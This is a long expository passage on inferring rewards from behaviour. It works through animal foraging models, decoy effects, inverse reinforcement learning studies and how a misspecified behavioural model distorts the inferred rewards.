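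In the model, an animal must survive a winter of 500 steps. It can store up to 10 units of energy, burns one unit per step, and dies if it runs out. The environment is either good or sparse and has a 2% chance of switching at each step. The animal can't see which state it is in. At each step, the animal feeds from a risky source, which provides an average of 1.8 units in good conditions and 0.8 in sparse ones, or from a safe source, which provides 1.4 and 1.2 respectively. It can choose between them about half the time, and otherwise only one is available.

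Under state-dependent valuation, the animal gives more weight to food that it finds when its reserves are low. With reserves r, it treats u units of food as if they were worth

u · e^(−0.2(r − 5))

One unit therefore counts as 1.82 when reserves are at 2 and as 0.55 when they are at 8. The animal moves its stored value for that source 2% of the way toward this figure and picks the source with the higher stored value.

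Halpern and Seeman compared this rule with always choosing the safe source and with a very simple memory they call a two-state automaton. The automaton switches to the risky source when that source yields two units, and back to the safe one when the risky source yields nothing. They also calculated how well an animal would do if it always knew the state of the environment, which is the best any rule could achieve. They simulated 100,000 winters for each rule, then tried a second setting in which both sources gave less food and the animal could choose 90% of the time.

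| Rule | Survival, original setting | Survival, second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment | about 91% | about 86% |
| Always safe | almost 91% | about 70% |
| Two-state automaton | over 85% | about 74% |
| State-dependent valuation | just under 80% | about 5% |

In the original setting, the safe source provides more energy than the animal burns, even in sparse conditions. The risky source's extra food in good conditions is of little use because the animal's reserves are usually near their limit. State-dependent valuation also responds slowly. Each meal moves a stored value 2% of the way to a new level, so it takes about 34 meals to move halfway, while the environment switches every 50 steps on average. An animal that has learned to like the risky source during a long good spell will keep choosing it well into the next sparse one.

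The comparison gives the simpler rules an advantage, since they work only if the animal knows which source is safe, while an animal that stores values can start without knowing. Halpern and Seeman answer that evolution could supply this knowledge if the sources kept their roles for long enough, or that the animal could work it out from its last 10 to 15 meals. They accept that state-dependent valuation might do better in a more complicated environment, but think someone should demonstrate one. They also acknowledge that their automaton would not produce the starlings' preferences.

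They suggest that animals may combine the two approaches, using stored values to learn about new sources and something like the automaton to follow changing conditions. In support, they cite Kacelnik's remark that animals begin to lose their preference for food they learned about in hard times once they have experienced both sources in the same state. If so, the values we infer from the first few tests will soon be out of date.

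The experiments are good evidence that animals value food this way, but the model is weak evidence for why they do. We therefore have to measure how heavily an animal weights past hunger, rather than calculate it by assuming that evolution found the best rule.

### Choice as a race

The sequential choice model, which Kacelnik and colleagues favor, explains how stored values can lead to a choice without any comparison of the options. An animal that meets a single option hesitates before taking it, usually for less time if the option is better. When it meets two options, both hesitations run at the same time, and the animal takes whichever option it is ready to take first. A common view in research on people is instead that choosers construct their preferences on the spot by comparing the options.

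*Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) gives an evolutionary reason for this. Suppose a bird has an independent 2% chance per second of finding each of two kinds of prey. It will find both in the same second 0.04% of the time, or about once for every 100 times it finds one alone. Selection should therefore act mainly on how animals respond to single items.

The model predicts that a bird will take an option faster, on average, when it has a choice than when that option is alone. Suppose a bird hesitates for an average of 2 seconds over a good option and 4 seconds over a poor one, and that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common. When both options are present, the bird takes the good one two-thirds of the time, and it hesitates for an average of 1.33 seconds whichever it takes. It takes the poor option only when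 it happens to hesitate over it for less time than over the good one, so it seems to take the poor option three times as fast in a choice as when that option is alone. If choosing required a comparison, we would expect it to take longer.

Monteiro and colleagues tested this with nine starlings and six keys, which gave between one and four pellets after 5 to 20 seconds. The birds' response times to single keys predicted which keys they preferred when choosing. Choosing took no extra time on average, and the birds responded faster when choosing than when shown a single key, especially when they picked a poor one. For one of the two poorest keys, they responded about 25 seconds faster.

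The results also suggest how starlings combine food and time. When two keys gave the same amount of food per second of delay, the birds preferred the one with more food and a longer wait. The rule that best predicted their ranking divided the amount of food by the sum of the delay and 8% of the gap between trials. Vasconcelos and colleagues made a similar assumption to explain the preference for early information, namely that starlings ignore the gap altogether.

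Other tests of the model had mixed results. For the two identical 10-second keys, simulated races based on single-key response times predicted that the birds would choose R over Q 70.3% of the time, almost exactly the observed 69.7%. But the simulations predicted that the birds would choose P over R only 62% of the time, and they did so 80% of the time. Kacelnik and colleagues list four studies in which animals responded faster when choosing between options than when offered only one, and two that found no difference. None of the six found that animals responded more slowly when choosing, as they would if comparing the options took time.

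If the model is right, response times are useful for reward inference because they measure value without requiring a choice. If a bird always picks patch A, its choices give an infinite estimate of how much better A is, but its hesitation when it finds only patch B would give a finite one. However, response times don't correct for the effects of learning. Starlings responded about as quickly to R as to P, although R took twice as long to deliver food.

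The race model can't by itself explain a violation of regularity, because it is a random-utility model if we treat a shorter hesitation as a higher value. With exponentially distributed hesitation times, it is exactly softmax. Adding D could make our forager choose A more often only by changing how long it hesitates over A or B. This change could happen gradually, because starlings hesitate longer over an option when the alternatives in their environment are richer, but a gradual change couldn't explain an effect that D had the first time it appeared.

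Monteiro and colleagues are also cautious about applying the model to people, who often choose from descriptions rather than experience. Somebody buying a house may well compare houses by location and quality, and take longer when there are more to consider.

### When one odor interferes with another

In the roundworm *C. elegans*, adding an option can immediately change the response to the others, and researchers have traced this effect to particular neurons. For *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (2019), Cohen, Teichman and colleagues put 200 to 400 worms on a plate with spots of attractive odors and counted how many went to each. In most combinations, adding a third odor did not change the ratio between the first two. The ratio did change in several combinations where the third odor activated a neuron that senses the preferred odor but not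 the neurons that sense the other one.

They explain this with divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response to one odor is divided by a total that includes the other odors it senses. For a neuron that senses odors X and Z,

response to X = strength of X / (σ + strength of X + strength of Z)

where σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 1 and X has a strength of 4. Two neurons sense X, and the worm averages their responses, which are both 4/5 = 0.80. Other neurons sense odor Y, which has a strength of 3, and respond with 3/4 = 0.75. The worm slightly prefers X. Now add odor Z, with a strength of 5, which only one of the X neurons can sense. That neuron's response to X falls to 4/10 = 0.40, and the average falls to 0.60. The worm now prefers Y, although Z itself gets a response of only 0.50 from its neuron.

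Experiments on mutants support this account. In worms with an extra copy of the neuron where the interference occurred, the preference reversed at lower concentrations of the third odor. The model also correctly predicted a violation for a combination of odors the researchers had not yet tried.

Cohen and colleagues considered whether the reversal might be useful, since in the wild the preferred odor combined with the third one might be a sign of something harmful. But when they mixed the two in one spot, the mixture attracted the worms more than the preferred odor alone did. They concluded that the reversal was a "bug" rather than a "feature", though they acknowledged that little is known about the worm's natural environment.

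*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear violation of regularity. Worms preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one. Adding a third odor, trimethylthiazole, reversed the ratio and raised diacetyl's share from about a third to more than half, even though only about 10% of the worms went to the new odor. Neither noise in fixed values nor a mixture of worms with different tastes can produce such a rise.

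The same three odors also produced a cycle of preferences. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The main cause seems to be that diacetyl in the background made worms avoid trimethylthiazole, but trimethylthiazole in the background did not make them avoid diacetyl. Mutants without the receptor for diacetyl remained attracted to trimethylthiazole. Such cycles were rare, occurring in only 3% of the 243 sets of three different attractants with statistically clear results.

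A learner that ignored this interference would have to give isoamyl alcohol different values depending on whether trimethylthiazole is present. If the interference occurs in the worm's senses, it belongs in the behavioral model, and isoamyl alcohol can have the same value in both cases.

### Building a rule into reward inference

To include a rule in reward inference, we write it into the behavioral model. For our forager, we could try a rule that gives a bonus to any option that dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. With β at 1, the log odds are

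ln[P(A)/P(B)] = v(A) − v(B) + b·[n(A) − n(B)]

where b is the bonus and n(A) is the number of options on the menu that A dominates.

A dominates D but B doesn't, because B gives less food than D. Without D, neither A nor B gets a bonus, so the even split means they are equally valuable. With D, the forager chooses A twice as often as B, so the bonus is ln 2, or 0.69. It chooses D a third as often as B, so D is worth 1.10 less than either of the others before the bonus. These values give the observed shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

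The fit is exact because we again used three numbers to match three independent shares. But the rule changes the value we infer for food. A and D take the same time, so the 1.10 difference between them must come from A's extra 1.8 units of food, which makes each unit worth 0.61. When we explained the same choices by a change in the background rate, each unit was worth 1. The forager chooses A six times as often as D in both cases, but under the rule, part of that preference comes from the bonus.

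We also can't tell from the choices whether D makes A more attractive or B less attractive. The predicted shares would be the same if D lowered B's score by 0.69, rather than raising A's, and were worth 1.79 less than A, rather than 1.10 less. We got 1.10 only because we assumed the rule adds a bonus for dominating and no penalty for failing to dominate.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for choice models in general. Its model starts with a value for each option and adds an adjustment for every other option on the menu, then for every pair of other options, and so on. A decoy effect appears as a positive adjustment to the option that dominates the decoy. Without further assumptions, we can infer from the choices only how the rest of the menu changes the difference in value between two options, not the adjustment to each one.

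They fitted DeepHalo to several sets of real choices, including shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. For trips not used in fitting, an ordinary softmax gave the chosen means of travel a typical probability of 18%, and DeepHalo gave it 22%. A version that allowed for the influence of at most two other options at a time fitted the data almost as well as the full model. But the data pool many travelers, so some of the apparent menu effects may be differences between people. For example, people who can't drive will have both different menus and different habits.

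DeepHalo can describe almost any effect of the menu but doesn't explain it. A more specific approach is to model the process that causes the mistakes. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study drivers who plan as if some objects around them didn't exist. In their model, a driver tends to notice an object if ignoring it would lead to a bad plan, but noticing each object takes effort. The driver may also have a bias toward or against noticing certain kinds of objects, such as ice. The method estimates these biases from the driver's route.

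They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their bias, and their routes therefore revealed little about that bias. The method also worked in a realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver.

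Banerjee and colleagues then gave routes from a driver biased against noticing ice to a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. The method could fit the routes by adding a reward for driving on ice and by adjusting how random and short-sighted the driver was. Even the best fit was poor. The biased driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed only one of them, behaved more erratically and sometimes never reached its destination. So a mistake in attention can't always be explained as an unusual preference, at least with the rewards they allowed.

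The method has not yet been tested on human drivers. It also recovers only the biases, because it assumes that the rewards are known. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not have noticed it, or may be in too much of a hurry to go around. The method can attribute the crossing to inattention only because the researchers specified in advance how much the driver wanted to arrive and how bad a crash would be.

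## Telling the explanations apart

Our forager's shift toward A when D is available has more than one possible explanation, as the driver's route across the ice did. Three of the models fit the forager's choices exactly, and the evidence against the fourth, noise, is only fairly good. To choose among the models, we need situations where their predictions differ.

The table compares one version of each model: a single softmax, a change in hunger, a change in the expected background rate, and a bonus for an option that dominates another. The first row shows what each model recovers for A and B. The other rows show the ratio of A choices to B choices each model predicts when we change one thing.

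| | Noise | Hunger | Background rate | Dominance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A compared with B | 0.32 higher | Equal without D, 0.69 higher with D | Food worth 4 more; extra time costs 4 without D, 3.31 with D | Equal, but A gets a 0.69 bonus with D |
| Many more choices from both menus | 1.4:1 on both | 1:1 without D, 2:1 with D | 1:1 without D, 2:1 with D | 1:1 without D, 2:1 with D |
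| D available, intake equalized | 1.4:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| D available, forager knows the background rate is unchanged | 1.4:1 | 2:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| D visible but unavailable | 1.4:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 if seeing D is enough | 2:1 if seeing D is enough |
| Trained with D, then offered only A and B | 1.4:1 | 2:1 at first | 2:1 at first | 1:1 |

### What each change can separate

Collecting more choices can distinguish noise from the other three models, but it can't distinguish those three from one another. With about 150 choices per menu, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift from 1:1 to 2:1. If the shift disappears as the data accumulate, it was most likely noise, but the forager may also have learned that D is not a sign of scarce food. Learning would make the shift fade gradually, whereas noise would be no more likely to produce an apparent shift in early choices than in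 late ones.

Equalizing intake separates hunger from a dominance bonus, as in the starling experiment. It separates hunger from the background rate only if the extra food doesn't change what the forager expects to earn. Free food between trials could equalize intake and also change that expectation, in which case the hunger and background-rate models would both predict 1:1. A meal before the session is better, because it reduces hunger but gives the forager little information about how quickly food will arrive later.

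To test the background-rate explanation directly, we could train the forager with a light that signals how long it will wait between items. If the forager expects 0.333 units per second, it should choose A over B 88% of the time, and if it expects 1 unit per second, only 12%. The noise and dominance-bonus explanations predict no change between signals. The hunger explanation predicts none until intake has had time to change, so the signaled periods should be short. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the forager may not have learned what the light means, or it may follow a built-in assumption that experience doesn't alter.

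Together, the intake and rate tests can identify whether hunger, the background rate or the bonus caused the shift, if only one of them did. But if hunger and the background rate each produced half the shift, removing either would leave a ratio of about 1.4:1, the same ratio expected if the shift was noise. The experimenter therefore needs a control condition in which D is available and nothing else has changed. The ratio there should be 2:1 if the causes combined and 1.4:1 if the shift was noise.

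Showing D without making it available rules out its effect on hunger but doesn't separate the background rate from the bonus. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* reports that mice foraged differently when an unavailable food was present, and suggests that the mice were responding sensibly to an apparent missed opportunity. But a fixed rule for comparing options could produce the same behavior.

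Studies of people have also found effects in opposite directions. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which people chose about equally between two paper clips. Another group first thought they could have a third, better clip. When it turned out to be unavailable, about four-fifths of them chose the clip that resembled it. But *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a study in which people saw three gambles for 8 seconds before one vanished. They were then less likely than they otherwise would have been to choose the gamble that the missing one had dominated. In both experiments the unavailable option was better than the one it resembled, whereas D is worse than A, so neither experiment shows what effect D would have.

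Experimenters should also repeat the original choices at the end. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, wallabies preferred the decoy food to each of the others both before and after the decoy trials, so a lasting change in taste is unlikely to explain their choices during those trials.

Changing which options are present during training separates a dominance bonus, which requires D to be available at the time of choice, from causes that persist after D is removed. A 2:1 ratio after training with D could come from hunger, a low expected rate, or different values for A and B that the forager stored because it learned them alongside D. A meal should remove the effect of hunger, and a signal of better conditions should remove the effect of the expected rate. If the preference persists after both, stored values become the best explanation.

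### Simulating choosers with known rewards

Before running any of these tests, we can simulate a forager whose rewards we know and check whether our methods recover them. We can check whether fitting a model returns the parameter values that generated the data (parameter recovery), and whether the model that generated the data also fits them best (model recovery). *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a beginner's guide to relating models to data. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* has a typical example with 200 simulated datasets. The true and recovered learning rates had a correlation of 0.95, and the model that had generated the data always came out best in the comparison.

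Our forager's two menus would fail the second check. If we simulated a forager with a dominance bonus, the hunger and background-rate models would fit its choices as well as the dominance-bonus model, no matter how many choices we simulated. The experimenter could discover this by simulation before offering any items.

Even when a model usually fits its own simulated data best, a best fit may be only weak evidence that the model is true. Suppose the hunger model fits best in 90% of datasets from simulated hungry foragers, but also in 60% of datasets from simulated foragers with a bonus. If both kinds of forager are equally common, the hunger model is correct for only 60% of the datasets it fits best. *The value of confidence* therefore reports both how often each model fits best when it is true and how often it is true when it fits best, which is the figure a researcher with real data needs.

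Poor recovery can also come from the fitting procedure. Zhu and colleagues showed that fitting their learning models is not a convex problem, so a search can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best. If this error occurs when fitting simulated data with known values, it may also occur with real data.

Nowak ran a much larger check on the model of humanitarian aid decisions, using an invented population with eight moral types. Each type gave different weights to seven ethical criteria, and Nowak fixed these weights before training the model. The simulated people made 98 million usable choices. The model recovered the overall order of the criteria exactly, and its groups matched the hidden types for about 84% of sessions. The model also passed all sixteen checks Nowak had specified in advance, although Nowak points out that two of them were easier than their titles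 suggest.

The simulated people chose by softmax, with values that were mostly weighted sums of the criteria, and the fitted model has much the same form. The check therefore shows that the method can recover the weights of people who choose roughly as it assumes. In Nowak's words, we learn "nothing about human values" from such checks. The check also doesn't show what would happen if real people responded to decoys or misunderstood the options. To find out, we would simulate people who follow one behavioral model and fit another. The check should also use a realistic amount of data, since Nowak expects the real study to provide only several thousand comparisons for each subgroup.

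### Testing on new menus and states

Researchers often set aside a random tenth of the choices and compare how well models predict them. This would not separate hunger, the background rate and the bonus as explanations for our forager's choices, because all three predict the same shares on the menus we already have. We need to set aside whole menus or whole states instead.

A second decoy, E, would provide a good test. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* describes the usual design, in which a decoy is clearly worse than only one of the other options, as D is. E could give 4.2 units of food in 4 seconds, so that B dominates it but A does not, because A takes longer than E.

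| Model, fitted without E | Predicted ratio of A to B when E is added |
|---|---|
| Noise | 1.4:1 |
| Hunger | More than 1:1 |
| Background rate | More than 1:1 |
| Dominance bonus | 1:2 |

The bonus now goes to B. The hunger model still predicts a shift toward A, because with a 5-second wait between items, E would lower the forager's intake about as much as D does. The background-rate model predicts the same shift if the forager treats any poor item as a sign of scarcity. Predicting an exact ratio with either model would require a further assumption about how strongly the forager responds to E, but the direction of the shift is enough to distinguish both models from the bonus.

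For a model with a formula for hunger, the equivalent test is to fit it to very hungry and fully fed animals and then predict the choices of animals in between.

If several models remain, we should report the range of rewards they imply. A and D take the same time, so we can estimate what a unit of food is worth under each model: 0.92 for noise, 1.00 for hunger (in the state with D) and for the background rate, and 0.61 for the bonus. If A took 4 seconds, like B, these values would predict that the forager chooses A between 92% and 98% of the time. Somebody deciding whether to supply a faster version of A can therefore ignore the disagreement between the models, but it matters to somebody who wants to know whether the forager really likes A more when D is present.

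Some of the range comes from the scale rather than from the models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) selects one of the reward functions that fit by adding a constraint, such as a fixed reward for one "anchor" action. We added a similar constraint by setting B's value to zero on both menus. This makes the estimates comparable, but it would hide a change that raised the values of A and B equally.

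Rawat and Rust cite a proof that we can predict behavior without settling on one reward function if we have observed the chooser in environments that differ enough in what follows each action. "Enough" means that no environment's transition probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. This is another reason to watch a forager under several background rates, although doing so helps only if the forager understands how each environment works.

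### Why better predictions don't prove better rewards

Nowak's model put the seven criteria in the right order but predicted only 71% of the simulated choices, because the rest of the variation was random. A model can therefore recover the reward well despite low predictive accuracy. Predictions can also improve while the inferred reward stays the same.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider all future rewards. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners on one shared reward function. Each planner counted rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians, and used a rough estimate of later rewards. They then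 froze the reward function and the planners, and fitted a "router" that mixes the planners according to the situation.

They tested the models on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used for training. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of moments at which the person took the action to which the model assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
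| One planner with limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several planners, same mix throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, mix depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The three versions with limited foresight use the same planners, trained on the same reward function, so a better reward can't explain why the last of them predicts best. A better reward could partly explain the improvement over the standard method, but the rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the 0.80 and 0.87 that Kim and colleagues got when they retrained their own method. Direct imitation, which copies people's actions without inferring what they want, was the most accurate of all, so accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the reward.

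The results are good evidence that limited foresight describes these pedestrians better than unlimited foresight does. The inferred reward favored moving forward over waiting in all ten types of road situation, even though the pedestrians waited more often than they moved in six of them. This is plausible, because someone who waits for a gap in the traffic still wants to get across. But the standard method's reward had the same property, so this doesn't favor the new method.

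During training, the researchers also added fixed rewards and penalties to the learned reward at the end of each attempt, including a penalty for collisions. The planners maximized the total, so the learned function may understate how much people wanted to avoid being hit.

Kim and colleagues don't treat the reward as the person's true one, or use it to predict behavior in environments that work differently. Predicting behavior in such environments would be the more informative test. If the same people crossed roads with faster cars, a reward that captured what they wanted should predict their new behavior better than imitation of their old behavior does.

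The estimates of foresight are uncertain too. In a recovery check, Kim and colleagues simulated people and estimated how much each one's foresight changed near a vehicle. The estimated rankings correlated with the true rankings at 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.77 for drivers. But the check kept the planners fixed, and the researchers warn that someone who merely acts more randomly near a vehicle could appear to have changed how far ahead they plan. They suggest changing people's foresight directly, for example with time pressure.

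### What dopamine can confirm

Brain recordings can provide evidence besides the choices. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used recordings of mice that explored an arena without any explicit reward. Software had divided their movements into ten recurring "syllables", such as grooming and sniffing, and the method inferred a reward for each move from one syllable to the next. In 159 sequences, the average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions.

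A correlation of 0.3 means the inferred rewards account for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. This is still more independent support for those rewards than a prediction score gives. An earlier study of the same mice also gives reason to expect a link, because it found that a simulated learner could reproduce the animals' transitions if it used their dopamine as its reward.

The method also inferred how much each reward varies, and its distributions resembled those of dopamine. This evidence is weaker because the researchers built some of the resemblance into the model. They let the rewards have a skewed distribution because earlier work had shown that dopamine signals are skewed. It would also be useful to compare how well dopamine correlates with the inferred rewards and with how often each transition occurs. Reward inference tends to give common actions high rewards, so if dopamine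 correlated equally well with frequency, the inferred rewards would have added little.

Dopamine is also an indirect measure of value. Many neuroscientists think it signals how much better or worse things are going than the animal expected, so a large reward that a mouse fully expects may produce a smaller dopamine response than a small, unexpected one. A correct reward function could therefore correlate poorly with dopamine, and a high correlation could reflect what the animal is learning rather than what it wants. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* claims only to recover a reward distribution that is compatible with the behavior under its assumptions, not the one true reward.

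In the running example, a stronger dopamine response to A when D is available would suggest that A's value had changed, but we couldn't tell from it whether the cause was hunger, a lower background rate or a bonus. To find out, we would still have to feed the forager or change the background rate.

### When only old records exist

Researchers can't change the conditions behind recorded choices, such as people's judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better. But they can look for cases where those conditions happened to vary, starting with repeated judgments.

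Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time. If every rater had the same 70% chance of choosing A, two judgments of this pair would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, whether they came from one rater or two. Suppose instead that three-quarters of raters prefer A, the rest prefer B, and each chooses their favorite 90% of the time. The overall share is still 70%, and two different raters still agree 58% of the time, but the same rater agrees with herself 82% of the time. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an archive that identifies raters and includes repeats, but not with pooled judgments alone. Raters may remember their first answer, though, so repeats should be far apart in time.

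Changes over time are harder to interpret. If raters start to prefer shorter answers late in the day, they may be tired, may have learned that long answers seldom contain anything useful, or may be receiving different questions. Comparing raters who started at different hours would help show whether the questions explain the change, but would not separate tiredness from learning.

Researchers can detect menu effects in an archive only if the same options appeared on different menus and the menus didn't depend on who was choosing. Some systems use a rater's earlier choices to decide what to show next, so a rater who likes detailed answers will see more of them. An apparent menu effect may then be a difference between raters. This problem doesn't arise if the software chose menus at random.

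### What to record in new data

Most of these difficulties are cheap to prevent when the data are first collected.

| What to record | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Every option on the menu, including any that was visible but unavailable | Effects of one option on another |
| Who made each choice, with some repeated menus | Noise and differences between choosers |
| The time of each choice and what the chooser recently ate, drank or did | Hidden states |
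| Recent gains and waits and, for people, what they expect | Beliefs about the environment |
| Where, and in what state, the chooser learned about each option | Stored values |
| Response times, including to options offered alone | Values of options the chooser rarely picks |
| How the experimenter or software selected each menu | Whether menu effects could be differences between choosers |

For raters who compare chatbot answers, recent activity would include how long they had been working, and beliefs would include what they thought the user needed. Asking raters why they chose an answer is also useful, but it serves a different purpose from asking what they expected. Raters may think of a reason only after choosing, whereas their stated expectations can be checked against what happened.

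## How much a wrong behavioral model distorts the rewards

Even with careful records, the behavioral model we assume will differ somewhere from the true one. This is called misspecification, and its effects vary widely. If we assume the wrong β for a bird that visits patch A 80 times and patch B 20 times, we misjudge how strongly it prefers A, but we still know that it does. Suppose instead that the bird always prefers B but can reach it on only one day in five. It makes the same 80 and 20 visits, and a learner that assumes both patches are always available will infer that A is worth 1.39 more. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, warn about this kind of mistake and about errors in modeling what a chooser knows and plans.

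### Simulating choosers with known biases

To measure the damage against known rewards, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased choosers. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes a chooser who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, a is an action, and s′ is a situation that may follow. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

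| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noise | A softmax average replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The chooser raises each probability to a power and rescales, so that likely outcomes seem almost certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less likely |
| Loss aversion | Rewards follow a logarithmic scale, with a separate weight for losses |
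| Duration neglect | The most rewarding moment counts instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness | γ is smaller, or the chooser plans only a few steps ahead |

These choosers acted in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. A learner observed up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function was. When it wrongly assumed softmax choice, it could end up further from the truth than if it had seen no choices.

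Suppose a bird would prefer a rich patch to the nearer patch in front of it, but plans only one step ahead and so doesn't consider the rich one. A learner starts with even odds on which patch the bird prefers, and assumes that the bird goes to its favorite 90% of the time. After three visits to the near patch, the learner gives a probability of about 0.14% that the bird prefers the rich patch, and further visits lower that probability.

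Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar failure with a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. A learner that assumes she plans well, apart from softmax noise, is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the learner attributes all her behavior to noise and returns roughly to its starting estimate. A learner that also considers hyperbolic discounting, which gives especially heavy weight to immediate unpleasantness, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

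An approximately correct model can avoid the worst errors. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it was still more accurate in many cases than a learner that assumed softmax. The same was true when the learner assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness. Finding out what kind of inconsistency an animal shows is therefore useful, even if we can't measure it precisely.

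The assumed level of noise matters too. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β can badly reduce accuracy, and that fitting β to the data helps even when people have systematic biases. One likely reason is that a learner with too high a β treats each choice as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose A and B differ in value by 1, and each is equally likely to be better. After one choice of B, the probability that B is better should rise to 73% if β is 1, but a learner that assumes a β of 5 will raise it to 99%.

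### Why a biased chooser can reveal more than an optimal one

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased chooser can reveal more about its rewards than an optimal one if the learner knows the bias. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion made the chooser more informative at one or more strengths. An optimistic chooser was the most informative after 30 actions.

The same effect appeared with a simulated driver trying to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight, so the learner typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the weight was high enough, and merged otherwise. The probability of the true weight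 then rose to about 50%.

Two options are enough to show that noise can be informative. Suppose A is worth some whole number from 1 upward and B is worth nothing. An optimal chooser always takes A, so an observer can't infer the number from its choices. A softmax chooser with β = 1 takes A 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2, and 95% if it is worth 3. Every value gives a different share, so an observer who knew the exact share could identify the value.

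In practice we observe only a limited number of choices. To distinguish a value of 9 from a value of 10, we would have to tell whether B is chosen about once in 8,100 choices or about once in 22,000. We would also have to know β.

### When small model errors cause large reward errors

Since no model is exactly right, we want small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that this can fail, but that it holds under certain conditions. They describe a reward function by a set of parameters, θ, and measure the reward error as the squared difference between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the model error by the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the chooser's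 actions.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when actions lie on a continuous scale. For any data and any assumed model, they can construct a chooser that differs from the model by as little as we like but has very different rewards from the ones we infer. In their example, a chooser picks a number between 0 and 1. It likes low numbers but has an overwhelming attraction to a tiny interval around 1. A learner sees it pick 1 and concludes that it likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the attraction has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to see.

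Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. If we plot the log of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. If this holds for both the true and the assumed model, then on average over possible datasets

squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the situations the chooser actually visits.

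We can check this on the bird with two patches. Let θ be the value of A minus the value of B, with β = 1. Suppose θ is 1, but the bird's slight habit of turning toward A has the same effect as adding 0.2 to θ. The bird chooses A 76.9% of the time instead of 73.1%, so the KL divergence between the two choice distributions is 0.0037. The learner infers that θ is 1.2, so the squared error is 0.04. If θ can be anywhere from −3 to 3, c is about 0.038, and the theorem guarantees that the squared error is at most 0.20.

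The guarantee is weaker for one-sided choices. In this example, c is at most the product of the two choice shares, which is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.01 when the bird chooses A 99% of the time. The condition can also fail altogether. In a small maze that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They tested the prediction with simulated choosers who were short-sighted, misunderstood their environment or were still learning a task. In each case, the inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to the chooser's real behavior. They also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and tried to infer the pad's location from their play. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed too early. The estimate improved as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play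 toward the way people really played. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, and the model of human play imitated all ten players pooled.

### Which errors keep the values in order

An estimate with a small squared error can still rank two options in the wrong order. Suppose A is worth 0.1 more than B, and the bird's habit is to turn toward B instead of A. The learner infers that B is worth 0.1 more. The squared error is again 0.04, but now a keeper who relied on the estimate would supply the wrong food.

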